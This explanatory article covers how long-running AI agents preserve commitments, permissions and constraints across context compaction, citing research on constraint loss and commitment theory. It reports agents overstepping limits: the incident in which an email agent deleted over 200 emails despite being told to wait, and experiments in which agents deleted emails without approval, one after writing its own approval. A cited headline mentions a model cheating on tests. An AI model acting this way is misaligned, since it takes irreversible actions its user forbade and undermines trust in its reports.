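# How Long-Running AI Agents Keep Track of Commitments, Authority and Unfinished Work

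## What a long-running agent has to carry forward

A long-running AI agent is software that uses a language model to pursue one goal over hours, days or weeks. Companies use these agents for jobs like migrating a large codebase, watching a data stream for anomalies, or working through a sales process in which each step waits on somebody's reply. During that time the agent makes promises, receives permissions, revises its plans and leaves steps half done, and its operators may stop it, restart it, copy it or replace its model with a newer one. The promises and permissions have to last through these changes, but a language model has no built-in way to keep them.

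The model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), returns a continuation, and retains nothing from one call to the next. Its context window is the limited amount of text it can read at one step, so anything that should affect the next action, whether the original goal or an email from last Tuesday, has to be in that window. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, assembles this input, runs the model's tools and stores its records. Much of what looks like memory in an agent is the model rereading the transcript, which is the running text of messages, tool calls and results. For example, when the model outputs a request to send an email, the harness sends the email, appends the request and the result to the transcript, and feeds the transcript back to the model for the next step.

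A session is one continuous stretch of such work, beginning with a fresh transcript. It ends when the agent finishes, the process crashes or somebody closes it. If the transcript nearly fills the context window before then, the harness can apply compaction, which replaces the transcript with a shorter version, usually a summary that a model writes. The summary may leave out an instruction that still applies. An agent can also start sub-agents to do part of its work. Each has its own context window, and the parent often sees only what the sub-agent reports back.

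### Why the work outlasts a session

A long-running agent has to carry information forward partly because its work can outgrow the model's context window. Osmani (2026), in *Long-running Agents*, a practitioner's overview of how companies build these systems, notes that even a window of a million tokens fills up, and that a model's performance degrades well before the limit. A new session then starts blank. Osmani borrows a comparison from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the shift before. Other reasons are unrelated to the window. A process that has worked through 200 documents in four hours can fail on the next one. A manager may take two days to approve a step, and a company may switch to a newer model halfway through a job.

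The common remedy is to keep some state outside the model. The simplest version, which practitioners call the Ralph loop, is a short script that picks the next unfinished task from a file, builds a prompt from it and any saved notes, and calls the agent. The script then runs tests on the result, appends what happened to a progress file, marks the task as done, failed or blocked, and starts again. Every pass begins with an empty transcript and reads what it needs from disk. This works well for code, where a fresh session can learn most of what it needs to know about the last one's work by running the tests. But a task list with only three statuses can't record that somebody outside the project is waiting for an answer, or that permission for a step expired yesterday.

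The best-known measure of how long agents can work comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which METR predicts that an agent will succeed half the time. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The model's time horizon was at least 16 hours, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. This figure is more a lower bound than a precise estimate, because only five of the 228 tasks in the test suite are that long, and METR marks everything above 16 hours as unreliable.

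The horizon also describes how hard a task is, not how long an agent keeps running. METR explains that agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do, so a task that takes a person 16 hours may take an agent a few. But Osmani relays Anthropic's report that a model coded autonomously for more than 30 hours in internal tests.

METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, and software can score the result. A job that depends on other people's replies and approvals is messier, and METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes those capabilities as getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a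 report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models remain weaker at judgment than at coding.

Figures from inside a company are less encouraging than the 16 hours. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that by October its agents completed, on their own, 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. Progress is quick, but a job of several weeks is still likely to be a series of shorter stretches, with people stepping in and a handover between each stretch and the next.

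### An office purchase over six weeks

Take an agent that buys office equipment for a company over six weeks. The details are these:

- The agent may spend up to 20,000 euros, until 30 June.
- It must place no order before the manager approves.
- It has promised supplier A an answer by 12 June.
- It is comparing two suppliers, A and B.
- It uses a sub-agent to collect quotes.
- On 10 June the company replaces the model that the agent runs on.

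Some of what this agent holds is plain fact, for instance that supplier A delivers faster than B. If a new session lacks that fact, it can email the suppliers and ask again. The promise to A is a commitment, meaning something one party owes another, and the agent still owes it even if the record is lost. Supplier A still expects an answer on 12 June and may be holding stock in the meantime. An agent that forgets the promise will break it, quite possibly with no sign inside the system that anything is wrong.

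An agent can also remember a permission perfectly but no longer have it. The manager's permission is delegated authority, which is permission that a principal (the person, organisation or agent on whose behalf an agent acts) has given, with a scope, limits and an end. On 1 July the sentence "you may spend up to 20,000 euros" will still be in the old transcript, but recalling it after the permission has ended won't help the agent and may do harm. The rule about approval, by contrast, is a standing constraint, a user's instruction about how to work that stays in force until revoked, even on days when nobody mentions it.

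Unfinished steps constrain the agent differently, because part of a step may already have taken effect outside it. If the process crashes after sending an order but before recording the supplier's confirmation, a new session that sees no confirmation may well order again. From here on, "obligation" means either a commitment or an assigned step of work that is still to be fulfilled.

The purchasing agent has to keep track of four things. The first is which model came before it. From 10 June the new model is the successor of the old one, its predecessor, and two days later it has to keep a promise it did not make. The second is who authorized what. The manager gave the agent a budget, and the agent gave its sub-agent the narrower job of collecting quotes, which does not include the right to accept one. The third is which plan is current. Buying from A and buying from B are branches, lines of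 work that start from the same earlier state, and a draft order left over from the abandoned branch looks much like a draft order from the chosen one. The fourth is what is still owed, and to whom.

Each of these four can change without the others, which is a large part of the difficulty. If the agent settles on B, it drops the plan to buy from A but still owes A an answer. If the manager has not approved anything by 12 June, the agent still has to answer A but may not place an order. A one-line summary such as "comparing A and B, quotes received, awaiting approval" is accurate, but it omits the deadline, so the successor could miss it.

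There are broadly two ways to carry all this across the breaks. The operator can leave everything in one long text, compacted where necessary, and rely on the model to reread it and work out what still holds. Or the harness can keep structured state outside the transcript, in records with defined fields and rules for which changes are permitted. Many working systems do some of both.

### Six questions about each record

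*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on persistent state in agents, provides a framework for what such records need to contain. It defines an always-on agent as one whose behaviour depends on state it accumulated earlier, beyond the current prompt or task. An agent that wakes once a day therefore qualifies if it acts on what it stored the day before, while one that runs continuously but wipes its state between requests does not.

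An agent fits the definition if it meets three conditions. It has an identity that persists across sessions or restarts, it owns durable state that it can change, and it can use that state in later actions. Notes that no session ever reads don't meet the third condition. Where the state has consequences, Ding and colleagues also require what they call temporal accountability. The system should keep a dated record of what it knew and why it acted, and provide a way to find and repair state that later proves bad. The purchasing agent meets the three conditions, at least until 10 June. Whether its identity survives the change of model depends on what the successor receives.

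The survey then lists six questions for each item of state. Authority concerns who or what permits the item to influence an action. The manager's word permits the agent to use the budget, but that permission no longer holds from 1 July. Scope concerns the user, task, tool, period or group for which the item may be used. The 20,000 euros are for office equipment, so an agent that also books travel should not spend them on that. Scope can widen gradually without anyone deciding that it should. Ding and colleagues describe a preference for fast checkout that builds up over many harmless exchanges until the agent treats it as permission to skip confirmation on a purchase.

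Mutability is whether an item can be revised, replaced, left to fade or locked, and how fast. A supplier's new quote should replace its old one, but the agent should not be able to edit its own spending limit. Provenance is the record of where a piece of information came from and how it was changed. A price the agent read in supplier B's own quote deserves more trust than the same price in a sub-agent's summary of three quotes. Once the summary has replaced the quotes, nobody can tell which supplier's terms it misstated.

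Recoverability is whether the system can undo what an item led to. If B's price turns out to be wrong, somebody has to find the comparison that used it and the draft order that followed. The agent can easily delete the draft, but it can't take back an email telling A that it has lost the contract. It can only send another. Finally, actionability is the kind of influence an item has on what the agent does. Some items only inform the agent, some express what a person prefers or set a policy, and others are skills it can use again or commitments it has to carry out. For example, "A delivers faster" is evidence that the agent may weigh, while "Answer A by 12 June" is a commitment to act by a given date.

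The questions overlap, as Ding and colleagues acknowledge. Provenance often proves authority, as when an approval counts because it demonstrably came from the manager. Actionability determines how strict the other answers have to be, since a mistaken piece of evidence may do little damage while a mistaken order can spend money. Ding and colleagues write a full record as s = ⟨v, a, c, m, p, r, k, τ⟩, where v is the content, a the authority, c the scope, m the mutability class, p the provenance, r the handle for recovery, k the actionability type and τ a logical timestamp. An ordinary note in a progress file has only v and perhaps τ, so a successor has to guess the other six fields from the surrounding text.

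Researchers have studied some of these fields much more than others. Ding and colleagues coded 435 works, nearly all from 2023 to 2026, by which operations on state they deal with and which of the six questions they touch, allowing several labels per work. Of these, 269 deal with retrieving state, 200 with writing it, 88 with auditing it, 66 with forgetting it, and 27 with rollback, which means returning records or files to an earlier saved state. Among the six questions, the works most often address mutability (160), then provenance (153), and least often authority (72). None of the works reports how often recovery succeeds after state has been corrupted, or what resources it requires.

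Ding and colleagues present the collection as a scoped map rather than a census, so the exact proportions deserve little weight. The direction of the gap is more reliable, because most of their search rounds specifically sought work on governance, rollback and related topics, which should have made the gap look smaller than it is. A second coder, working blind on 236 of the works, agreed with the first at 0.82 on the operations and 0.74 on the six questions, so the count for authority is somewhat less reliable than the count for retrieval. The gap is also partly closing. The share of each year's works that touch forgetting, auditing or rollback rose from 12% to 46% over the period, though rollback alone stayed under 10%.

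A count of papers cannot show that the neglected topics matter. Ding and colleagues argue that where a system both retains state and lets it have consequences, leaving that state ungoverned is a design choice that needs a defence. They also consider the sceptical view that the neglect is sensible because most agent state is disposable, a wrong preference can be overwritten, and an agent that serves one trusting user gains little from fine-grained permissions. They concede the point for state that really is short-lived, but argue that systems meeting their condition are already common, because production systems hold credentials, permissions and lists of open tasks whose corruption persists across sessions. How common such systems are remains open to dispute, but the office purchase meets the condition, since its records have to outlive the model that wrote them and determine whether the company's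 money gets spent.

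## Keeping everything in the transcript, and what summarising loses

The simplest way to carry work across days is to leave everything in the transcript and let the model reread it. Nobody then has to decide in advance what counts as a promise or a permission. The harness keeps supplier A's email word for word, so the agent can still find that A asked for an answer "by noon" if that later matters. There is also no separate record that could contradict the transcript. If the purchasing agent also kept a list of open obligations, the list might mark the answer to A as sent while the transcript contains only a draft, and somebody would have to work out which was right.

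Something, usually another model, has to choose what goes into a structured record, and anything it misses is left out. Keeping the full transcript avoids this step, so it is a sensible default for a job that fits comfortably in the context window. Only a direct comparison on the same tasks can show whether an explicit record does better.

### Missing, unused and overridden text

An agent can break an earlier instruction in three ways. The text may be missing because the harness cut it or a summary left it out, so the model could not have followed it. The text may be present but unused. For example, "place no order before the manager approves" may still be there, 90,000 tokens back, but have no effect on what the model writes next. Or the text may be overridden, meaning that the model takes it into account but acts against it, perhaps because a later "keep going" outweighs it.

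Lost, overlooked and overridden instructions need different remedies. Storing an instruction somewhere safer helps only if it would otherwise be lost. Repeating it near the end of the input helps if the model would otherwise overlook it. If the model registers an instruction but overrides it, the operator needs a gate, which is software between the agent and its tools that can advise on an action or refuse it. It is hard to tell from outside whether an instruction was overlooked or overridden unless the model's output mentions it before the model breaks it.

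How well models use very long inputs depends on the task. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 a list of 15,000 web addresses, about 500,000 tokens, and asked 200 times whether a particular address was on it. The model was wrong 2% of the time. It missed 4% of the addresses that were on the list but never reported one that wasn't. This is a good result, but it comes from a single control run, and each question specified exactly what to look for.

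Standing constraints are harder, because nothing in the current request points back to them. "Email Sarah and let her know I'll be late" does not mention that the user asked, hours ago, to see every draft first. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ConPACT, a test suite for instructions of this kind. The paper is mainly about compaction, but it includes a control in which OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b received full histories of about 100,000 tokens, with one constraint in the first user message, and then chose between an action that complied and one that did not. It complied in 65% of cases when the history consisted of tool use, 71% when it was a research task and 59% when it was a chat. With no constraint, the figures were 46%, 49% and 51%. When the constraint came directly after a compacted history, compliance was between 93.5% and 99.7%.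 The model was therefore able to follow these instructions, but did so much less often when they were far back in the history.

For two smaller models, keeping the distant constraint in the transcript let a person look it up but barely changed how often the models complied. On the tool-use histories, Qwen3-30B-A3B complied in 45.7% of cases when the constraint was in the text and 44.5% when it wasn't. For Gemma-4-E4B, the figures were 39.3% and 37.9%. Both models did better on a short summary than on the full text, even though the summaries kept fewer than a fifth of the constraints.

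None of the three is a frontier model, and a frontier model would probably do better. But the lookup test on Opus 4.8 isn't enough to confirm this, because finding an item on request is easier than remembering, unprompted, that a rule applies.

### How compaction works

The harness counts tokens and compacts the transcript when it passes a threshold, such as 95% of the context window. Many systems compact much earlier because models reason worse as their input grows, which researchers call context rot. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2025 that found accuracy fell by 14% to 85% as inputs lengthened, even when all the relevant information was present. It also notes that Anthropic recommends compacting at only 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some kinds of work.

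The harness then sends the history to a model with a fixed instruction to summarise whatever will help the work continue. Anthropic's default prompt covers the current state, next steps and lessons learned, but not the user's constraints. Some agents try measures that take less compute before summarising. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, first compresses large tool outputs, and OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, can delete the outputs of old tool calls.

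The summary then replaces the transcript. The harness usually keeps the full history in storage, but the model no longer reads it. The next compaction summarises text that already includes the previous summary. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, shows users a warning that repeated compactions can make the model less accurate.

An agent could avoid these layers of summaries by going back to the stored history for every request. For a coding session of 800,000 tokens, Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that writing a fresh 100,000-token summary would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes per request, at the prices and speed of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Caching lowers the price of the input but not of the output.

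Tirmazi and colleagues' main contribution is a theorem about how short a summary can be. They treat one compaction as a problem in one-way communication, a standard setting in computer science. Alice knows the whole history and can send Bob a single message of at most B bits. Bob then receives a question and has to answer it from the message alone. The one-way communication complexity is the smallest B that lets Bob keep his error at or below some level ε. The theorem states that this is also the length of the shortest summary that keeps a later model's error at or below ε. The proof is brief because the two problems have the same parts. The summary's writer corresponds to Alice and its reader to Bob, so any pair of methods that works in one setting works equally well in the other.

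Because of this equivalence, the many lower bounds that computer scientists have already proved on such messages also apply to summaries. Suppose an agent has recorded N software packages, each identified by a string of m bits, and a user may later ask whether any of them is on a list of vulnerable packages. Whatever the prompt or model, a summary that always supports the right answer needs on the order of N × m bits, roughly as many as the full record of packages.

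The theorem is also relevant to how agents compact their history. Some agents select items to keep, and others rewrite the history freely. Tirmazi and colleagues construct a case in which rewriting needs n bits and selection needs n log₂ n bits, so selection can be strictly worse.

The bounds concern how much information a summary must hold, and an actual model may be unable to write or read the most efficient summary. The theorem also does not cover a questioner who sees the summary before choosing the question. It covers only a single compaction, which is the most favourable case because each later compaction can only lose more information.

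The theorem rules out short summaries when later questions might concern anything in a long history. It is less of an obstacle for promises and permissions, because they can be short. "Place no order before the manager approves" is seven words and fits in a summary of several hundred. If the summary omits it, the cause is a bad guess about what will matter, which a better method could in principle correct.

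Tirmazi and colleagues also tested the compaction service Anthropic offers to developers, using Opus 4.8 and the same 15,000 addresses. They told the model in advance that it would only have to say whether given addresses were on the list. Across three runs it answered 50.5%, 53.5% and 55.5% of the questions wrongly, no better than guessing. The summaries described the list in general terms, for instance as containing many phishing links, with a note that its contents could not be reproduced. A Bloom filter of the same size, a compact data structure designed for this purpose, would have got about a third of the questions wrong. Tirmazi and colleagues note that this is one service on one unusual workload. But the error rate with the full text was 2%, so the result shows how completely compaction can remove information that a model would otherwise have used well.

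### The deleted emails

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected her main email inbox to OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can act on a user's accounts. According to TechBriefly (2026), she asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a smaller, low-stakes test inbox, but on her main inbox the agent deleted more than 200 emails. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), she said it was humbling to tell the agent "Confirm before acting" and then watch it clear the inbox at speed.

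Yue herself said that the agent lost her instruction when it compacted its context, as recorded on the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page. According to that page, the agent attempted to delete emails, so accounts differ on the extent of the damage. Yue's diagnosis alone can't establish the cause, but Wang and colleagues modelled an experiment on the incident to test whether compaction has this effect.

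In one experiment, gpt-oss-120b received an inbox of 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens, and was asked to suggest deletions with the constraint "don't act until I tell you to". When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it using OpenClaw's prompt. A scripted user then sent messages such as "Keep going" but never approved a deletion. The delete tool worked without any further check, so the only safeguard was the model's compliance with the constraint.

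The agent deleted emails in none of 100 sessions before compaction and in 30 of 100 afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had dropped the constraint. When the scripted user restated the constraint in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell to 13. Comparing the two conditions after compaction is fairer than comparing sessions before and after it, because both later conditions started from the same summary and mailbox, while the earlier sessions were at an earlier stage of the job. The sample is smaller than it looks because the 100 sessions come from 20 compacted runs, each continued with five different phrases. The 25 sessions in which the constraint survived therefore represent five of the 20 summaries.

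The other 13 failures matter more than the 30 for choosing a remedy. In these sessions the constraint was in the most recent user message, so it was neither missing nor far back in the transcript. In one, the agent wrote its own approval-like statement and deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time, and eventually deleted eight emails. The request for confirmation suggests that the model had registered the instruction but acted against it, which no method of preserving text would have prevented.

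### What ConPACT measured

ConPACT extends the test from one inbox to many histories and instructions. Wang and colleagues wrote 15 standing constraints, which they call "side constraints", three for each of five types. Action constraints limit what the agent may do, and information constraints limit what it may disclose. Process constraints govern how it reaches a result, for example by requiring a web search before it answers. Preference constraints decide between equally good options, and output constraints set the form of the reply. The researchers inserted each constraint into 50 histories of about 100,000 tokens, which gave 750 instances for each compaction method in each of three settings: chat, tool use and research. A judge model, GPT-5.4, then decided whether the constraint was still present in the compacted text. It agreed with a human annotator on all 50 cases that both checked.

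These are the shares of constraints that survived one compaction when the constraint appeared once, in the first user message:

| Method of compaction | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| LLMLingua-2 (deletes less informative tokens) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Anthropic prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic prompt | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
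| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, OpenClaw's prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The models kept 17% of the constraints on average, but GPT-5.4-mini, the only proprietary model in the table, kept about half, while the others averaged about 6%. GPT-5.4-mini was also tested on longer histories (220,000 tokens) and fewer instances (300). Wang and colleagues did not test larger frontier models as compactors, partly because the GPT-5.4-mini runs had already cost about $800. The 17% is therefore a poor estimate of how much a frontier model would keep. However, even with OpenClaw's prompt, which has a dedicated heading for constraints and preferences, GPT-5.4-mini kept only 6.7% of the constraints in the chats.

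The chats may be a harder test than real use, because Wang and colleagues assembled each one from about 128 separate conversations. An instruction from the first conversation might reasonably look obsolete by the last, even though it was worded to apply for the rest of the session. Most methods also did badly on the research histories, which don't have this problem because each is a single, unbroken task.

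Retention depended heavily on the length of the history. In the tool-use setting, it reached about 90% with histories of 10,000 tokens and fell steadily as the histories grew, while the summaries stayed at roughly a few hundred tokens. Compacting earlier may therefore help, but it also means compacting more often, and Wang and colleagues measured only single compactions.

Retention also depended on where the constraint appeared. For gpt-oss-120b with OpenClaw's prompt on tool-use histories, it was 36% for a constraint in the first user message, 57% for one in the middle and 80% for one in the last. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the distance from the instruction to summarise, which comes at the end. Consistent with this, halving the length of the history raised retention to 59% for a constraint in the first message and left it almost unchanged for one in the last. In the office purchase,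 the manager is likely to state the approval rule once, at the start, where constraints were retained least often.

Emphatic wording helped a little. For gpt-oss-120b with the Anthropic prompt, adding "This is an important constraint" raised retention from 9% to 22%, saying that the instruction held for the rest of the session raised it to 18.5%, and doing both raised it to 24%. Repeating the constraint also helped, but the gains tailed off after about ten repetitions. The model tended to keep preferences best and process constraints worst, but it lost nearly two-thirds of the constraints even in the best-kept type.

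Inserted instructions are artificial, so Wang and colleagues also collected 126 constraints that people had written in GitHub issues, along with the records of coding agents that had worked on those issues. No method kept more than 28.6% of the constraints. Keeping only the last five turns preserved 17.5%, much more than in the controlled tests, because the agents sometimes repeated the constraint as they worked.

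Losing the text of a constraint made the agent less likely to follow it. For six of the constraints, the researchers let gpt-oss-120b write freely and call tools instead of choosing between two answers. It complied in 73% of cases with the full history, 32% after compaction, and 99.7% when the constraint came after the compacted text. It acted as the constraint required in 28% of cases without being given it, so compaction removed nearly all of the constraint's effect.

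### Keeping constraints outside the summary

The most direct fix is to stop relying on the summary for constraints. Telling the summariser to preserve them is not enough. When Wang and colleagues added that instruction to the Anthropic prompt, retention in the chats rose from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3.

Their alternative is a small separate model, Qwen3.5-9B, that reads each user message as it arrives. It checks whether the message contains an instruction that would still apply if the user asked about something unrelated several turns later. If so, it adds a one-sentence version to a registry, which the harness attaches to every summary. The registry held 90.3% of the constraints in the chats, 93.7% in tool use and 95.1% in research, and compliance rose to between 93% and 96%. Action constraints, which are perhaps the most dangerous to lose, had the lowest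 retention, at 88% on average. The extra work took at most 13 seconds for a history of 100,000 tokens.

This is a large gain for a simple change, but it covers less than the purchasing agent needs. The extractor looks only at what the user says, so it would miss the promise the agent made to supplier A in its own email. The procedure adds constraints and suppresses duplicates, but Wang and colleagues describe no step for removing a constraint that no longer applies. After the manager approves the order, the registry would still contain the instruction not to place any orders. The reported scores also come from the inserted constraints, not the ones people wrote in GitHub issues. Having the constraint in view does not guarantee compliance either, as the 13 inbox failures show.

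*Compress the Context, Keep the Commitments* (Trukhina and Vashkelis, 2026) proposes a more general scheme called Context Codec. It breaks the history into "semantic commitments", which include any fact, decision, preference or limit that could make a later answer right or wrong, not just things owed. Each one becomes a record with a type, subject, predicate, value, modality (such as "must" or "prefer"), scope, source, confidence and risk if lost. For example, "No external libraries" and "don't use libs" both become a record that gives "external libraries allowed" the value "false". Software can then detect a conflict if a later record has the same subject, predicate and scope but the value "true".

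The system ranks these records, writes the most important ones in a compact notation, and decodes the result to check that they were preserved. When confidence is low or the stakes are high, it keeps the original wording. Besides helping with checks, the source field shows who gave an instruction, which the agent needs to know to judge whether that person had the authority to give it.

Trukhina and Vashkelis also name ways a compressed text can go wrong, several of them subtler than omission. "350 agents" can become "several agents". A rejected option can reappear as one still under consideration, or a ban can become a permission. In the office purchase, a check for missing topics would not catch a summary that changed "may spend up to 20,000 euros" to "will spend 20,000 euros".

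There is little evidence for the scheme. Trukhina and Vashkelis tried it on five short examples of 68 to 131 tokens, and they chose the commitments, wrote the compressed versions and scored them themselves. Free prose kept 61% of the commitments. Their notation and carefully structured prose both kept all of them, but the notation shortened the text by 22% and the structured prose by 24%. As they acknowledge, the case for the notation depends on being able to check, compare and merge records, and any commitment the extractor misses is lost whatever the format. Their records also have no fields for who owes something to whom, so "answer A by 12 June" would fit only awkwardly.

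### Removing whole steps and checking summaries

*Beyond Compaction* (Semenov and Dorofeev, 2026) describes an agent that avoids summaries altogether. The agent divides its work into episodes as it goes, labels each as exploration or action, and declares at the start of each action which explorations that action relies on. Once the context exceeds a set limit, ordinary software deletes material in a fixed order. It deletes the oldest finished action first, and keeps an exploration as long as any action that relies on it remains. Within an episode, it deletes bulky search results before smaller items. It never deletes anything the user wrote, so the manager's rule about approval would survive in its original words.

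They tested this with GPT-5.4 and a budget of 80,000 tokens. The agent worked through all 89 tasks of Terminal Bench 2.0, a set of command-line problems, in one continuous session of more than 80 million tokens. It solved 68.25% of them, compared with 68.40% when each task had a fresh session. On three other benchmarks, the two set-ups scored within about three points of each other. But the tasks are independent, so the agent could succeed at the fiftieth while remembering nothing of the first 49. The experiment shows that old work did not get in the way, but it did not test whether the agent could carry obligations forward.

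A small case study on the Linux kernel is more relevant because its later tasks built on earlier ones. After ordinary compaction, the agent had to search the code again for details that structured eviction kept. Both versions of the agent completed the first three tasks and struggled with the fourth.

The method depends on the agent's own labels, and a wrong label can lead to the deletion of material that the agent still needs. It also deletes actions first, on the assumption that their effects persist in the environment, where the agent can inspect them. This makes sense for a file edit. But when the purchasing agent emails supplier A to promise an answer by 12 June, that email is an action, so it is among the first things deleted. The promise would still be in the sent mail, but the agent would need a reason to look there.

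Slipstream, a system built by Chen and colleagues, still summarises the agent's history but checks the summary before the agent uses it. Ordinarily the agent stops while a model writes the summary and then continues from it, so an error in the summary affects every later step and goes undetected. In Slipstream, the agent keeps working from the full history while the summary is being written, which gives it time for two to four more steps on average. A judge model then checks whether the summary contains the facts the agent used in those steps and whether it supports the same plan. If not, the system adds the missing material to the summary.

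They tested this with two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Seed-OSS-36B, on coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified and web research tasks from BrowseComp. Accuracy rose by 1.3 to 8.8 percentage points over ordinary compaction, and the agents finished 11% to 40% sooner. On the coding tasks, running the two processes side by side without the judge kept most of the time savings but did not improve accuracy, so the accuracy gain there came from the judge's check. About 90% of the failures that Chen and colleagues found after ordinary compaction were omissions, and the rest involved invented or altered content.

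Slipstream can catch only errors that show up in the next few steps. On these benchmarks, 97% of errors on the research tasks appeared in the first step, and 88% of those on the coding tasks appeared within three. But errors involving obligations often take longer to appear. If the harness compacts the purchasing agent's history on 3 June, the agent may spend the next few steps collecting quotes from supplier B, and a summary that omits the promise to A would be consistent with those steps. The omission would show up only on 12 June, after the system had accepted the summary.

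## How a commitment is written down and changes status

A designer who wants to keep the promise to supplier A in a separate record first has to decide what a promise consists of. Computer scientists worked on this question long before language models, in the field of multi-agent systems, which studies programs that act for different owners and have to deal with one another.

Munindar Singh, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, set out much of the theory. *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems* (Singh, 1999) defines a commitment as a relation between four things. The debtor makes the commitment to the creditor, and the discharge condition is what the debtor has to bring about. The context group is the organisation or community whose rules apply and which settles disputes. For example, if a seller on eBay commits to ship goods to a buyer, eBay is the context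 group and can penalise a seller who doesn't ship.

Later work mostly uses the form C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent), which means the debtor owes the creditor the consequent if the antecedent becomes true. For example, C(buyer, seller, goods, pay) is a buyer's commitment to pay the seller if the goods arrive. In an unconditional commitment, the antecedent is "true".

Singh insists that these conditions are about the world, not what an agent believes, unless they explicitly mention somebody's beliefs. So "send A an answer" and "make sure A knows our answer" are different commitments. If the email bounces, the agent may have kept the first but not the second.

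### Seven operations

A new commitment normally starts as conditional. It becomes detached when the antecedent becomes true, and from then on the debtor owes the consequent. *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* diagrams the other statuses. A commitment is satisfied when the consequent comes about, and expired when the antecedent can no longer happen. It is violated if the debtor fails to deliver after it has detached, and terminated if it ends without success or failure. The parties can also suspend a commitment and reactivate it later.

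These are the operations that move a commitment from one status to another:

| Operation | Who may perform it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Create | The debtor | Conditional, or detached at once if there is no antecedent |
| Detach | Whoever makes the antecedent true | Detached |
| Discharge | The debtor, by bringing about the consequent | Satisfied |
| Cancel | The debtor, within the context group's rules | Terminated if still conditional, violated if already detached |
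| Release | The creditor or the context group | Terminated |
| Assign | The creditor or the context group | Same commitment, new creditor |
| Delegate | The old debtor, the new debtor or the context group, depending on the account | New debtor, with the old one's position in dispute |

Yolum and Singh (2002), in *Flexible Protocol Specification and Execution*, turned most of these operations into rules that software can apply. They used the event calculus, a logic for working out which facts hold after which events. When the goods arrive, one rule ends the buyer's conditional commitment to pay and starts an unconditional one. If the buyer pays before the goods arrive, another rule ends the conditional commitment and starts nothing, because the buyer has already paid. At the end, the software only has to check whether any unconditional commitment is still open, which would mean that somebody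 has not done what they committed to do, so it doesn't need to require a fixed order of messages.

A commitment can end early if the debtor cancels it or the creditor releases the debtor from it. Yolum and Singh note that a debtor who cancels usually takes on another commitment to compensate. A debtor who has been released owes nothing further.

### Whether the first debtor stays liable

Accounts of delegation differ on whether the original debtor remains responsible. In Yolum and Singh's version, delegation ends the old commitment and creates a new one with a new debtor, so the original debtor is free. In Singh's later course slides, *Service-Oriented Computing* (2019), delegation also replaces the debtor, but the original one "remains ultimately responsible (in our work)".

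The later version suits AI agents better. Suppose the purchasing agent delegates the task of answering supplier A to a sub-agent. Under the 2002 rule, supplier A would have a claim only on the sub-agent, which may no longer exist on 12 June. The supplier didn't agree to the change and probably doesn't know about it.

Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, built a team of language-model agents in which an agent that delegates a task must monitor it and step in when something goes wrong, until the commitment ends. The agent that receives the task has no obligation until it accepts. Each commitment's record contains an identifier, a version, the two parties, the requested outcome and the terms. The terms include an activation condition, a completion criterion, a scope, a budget and timing. The system's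 rules forbid actions that don't fit the commitment's current status, such as starting work on a request that no agent has accepted.

The system was tested on Claw-Eval, a set of tasks with deliberately introduced failures, and the tools were divided so that no agent could finish alone. With GPT-5.4, the full system scored 72.8, compared with 60.4 without the delegator's explicit responsibility and 56.6 without the record of status. Removing any other component also lowered the score, so these drops may partly come from breaking a design whose parts depend on each other. Because the agents shared one mission, the result is better evidence that continuing responsibility helps a team recover from failures than that it protects an outsider to whom a commitment is owed.

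### An intention has no creditor

AI researchers used the word "commitment" before this theory existed, to mean an agent's attachment to its own plan. Singh calls this a psychological commitment, as opposed to a social one, in his retrospective essay *Commitments in multiagent systems*. He recalls that planning researchers in the 1970s advised agents to make as few of these commitments as possible and keep their options open.

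The philosopher Michael Bratman gave the standard account of this kind of commitment in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). On his account, an intention is a settled part of a plan. The agent does not reconsider it at every step, because that would make planning pointless. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque formalized this idea in logic in "Intention Is Choice with Commitment" (1990). Roughly, their agent keeps a goal until it believes that it has achieved the goal, that the goal is impossible, or that its reason for pursuing the goal no longer holds.

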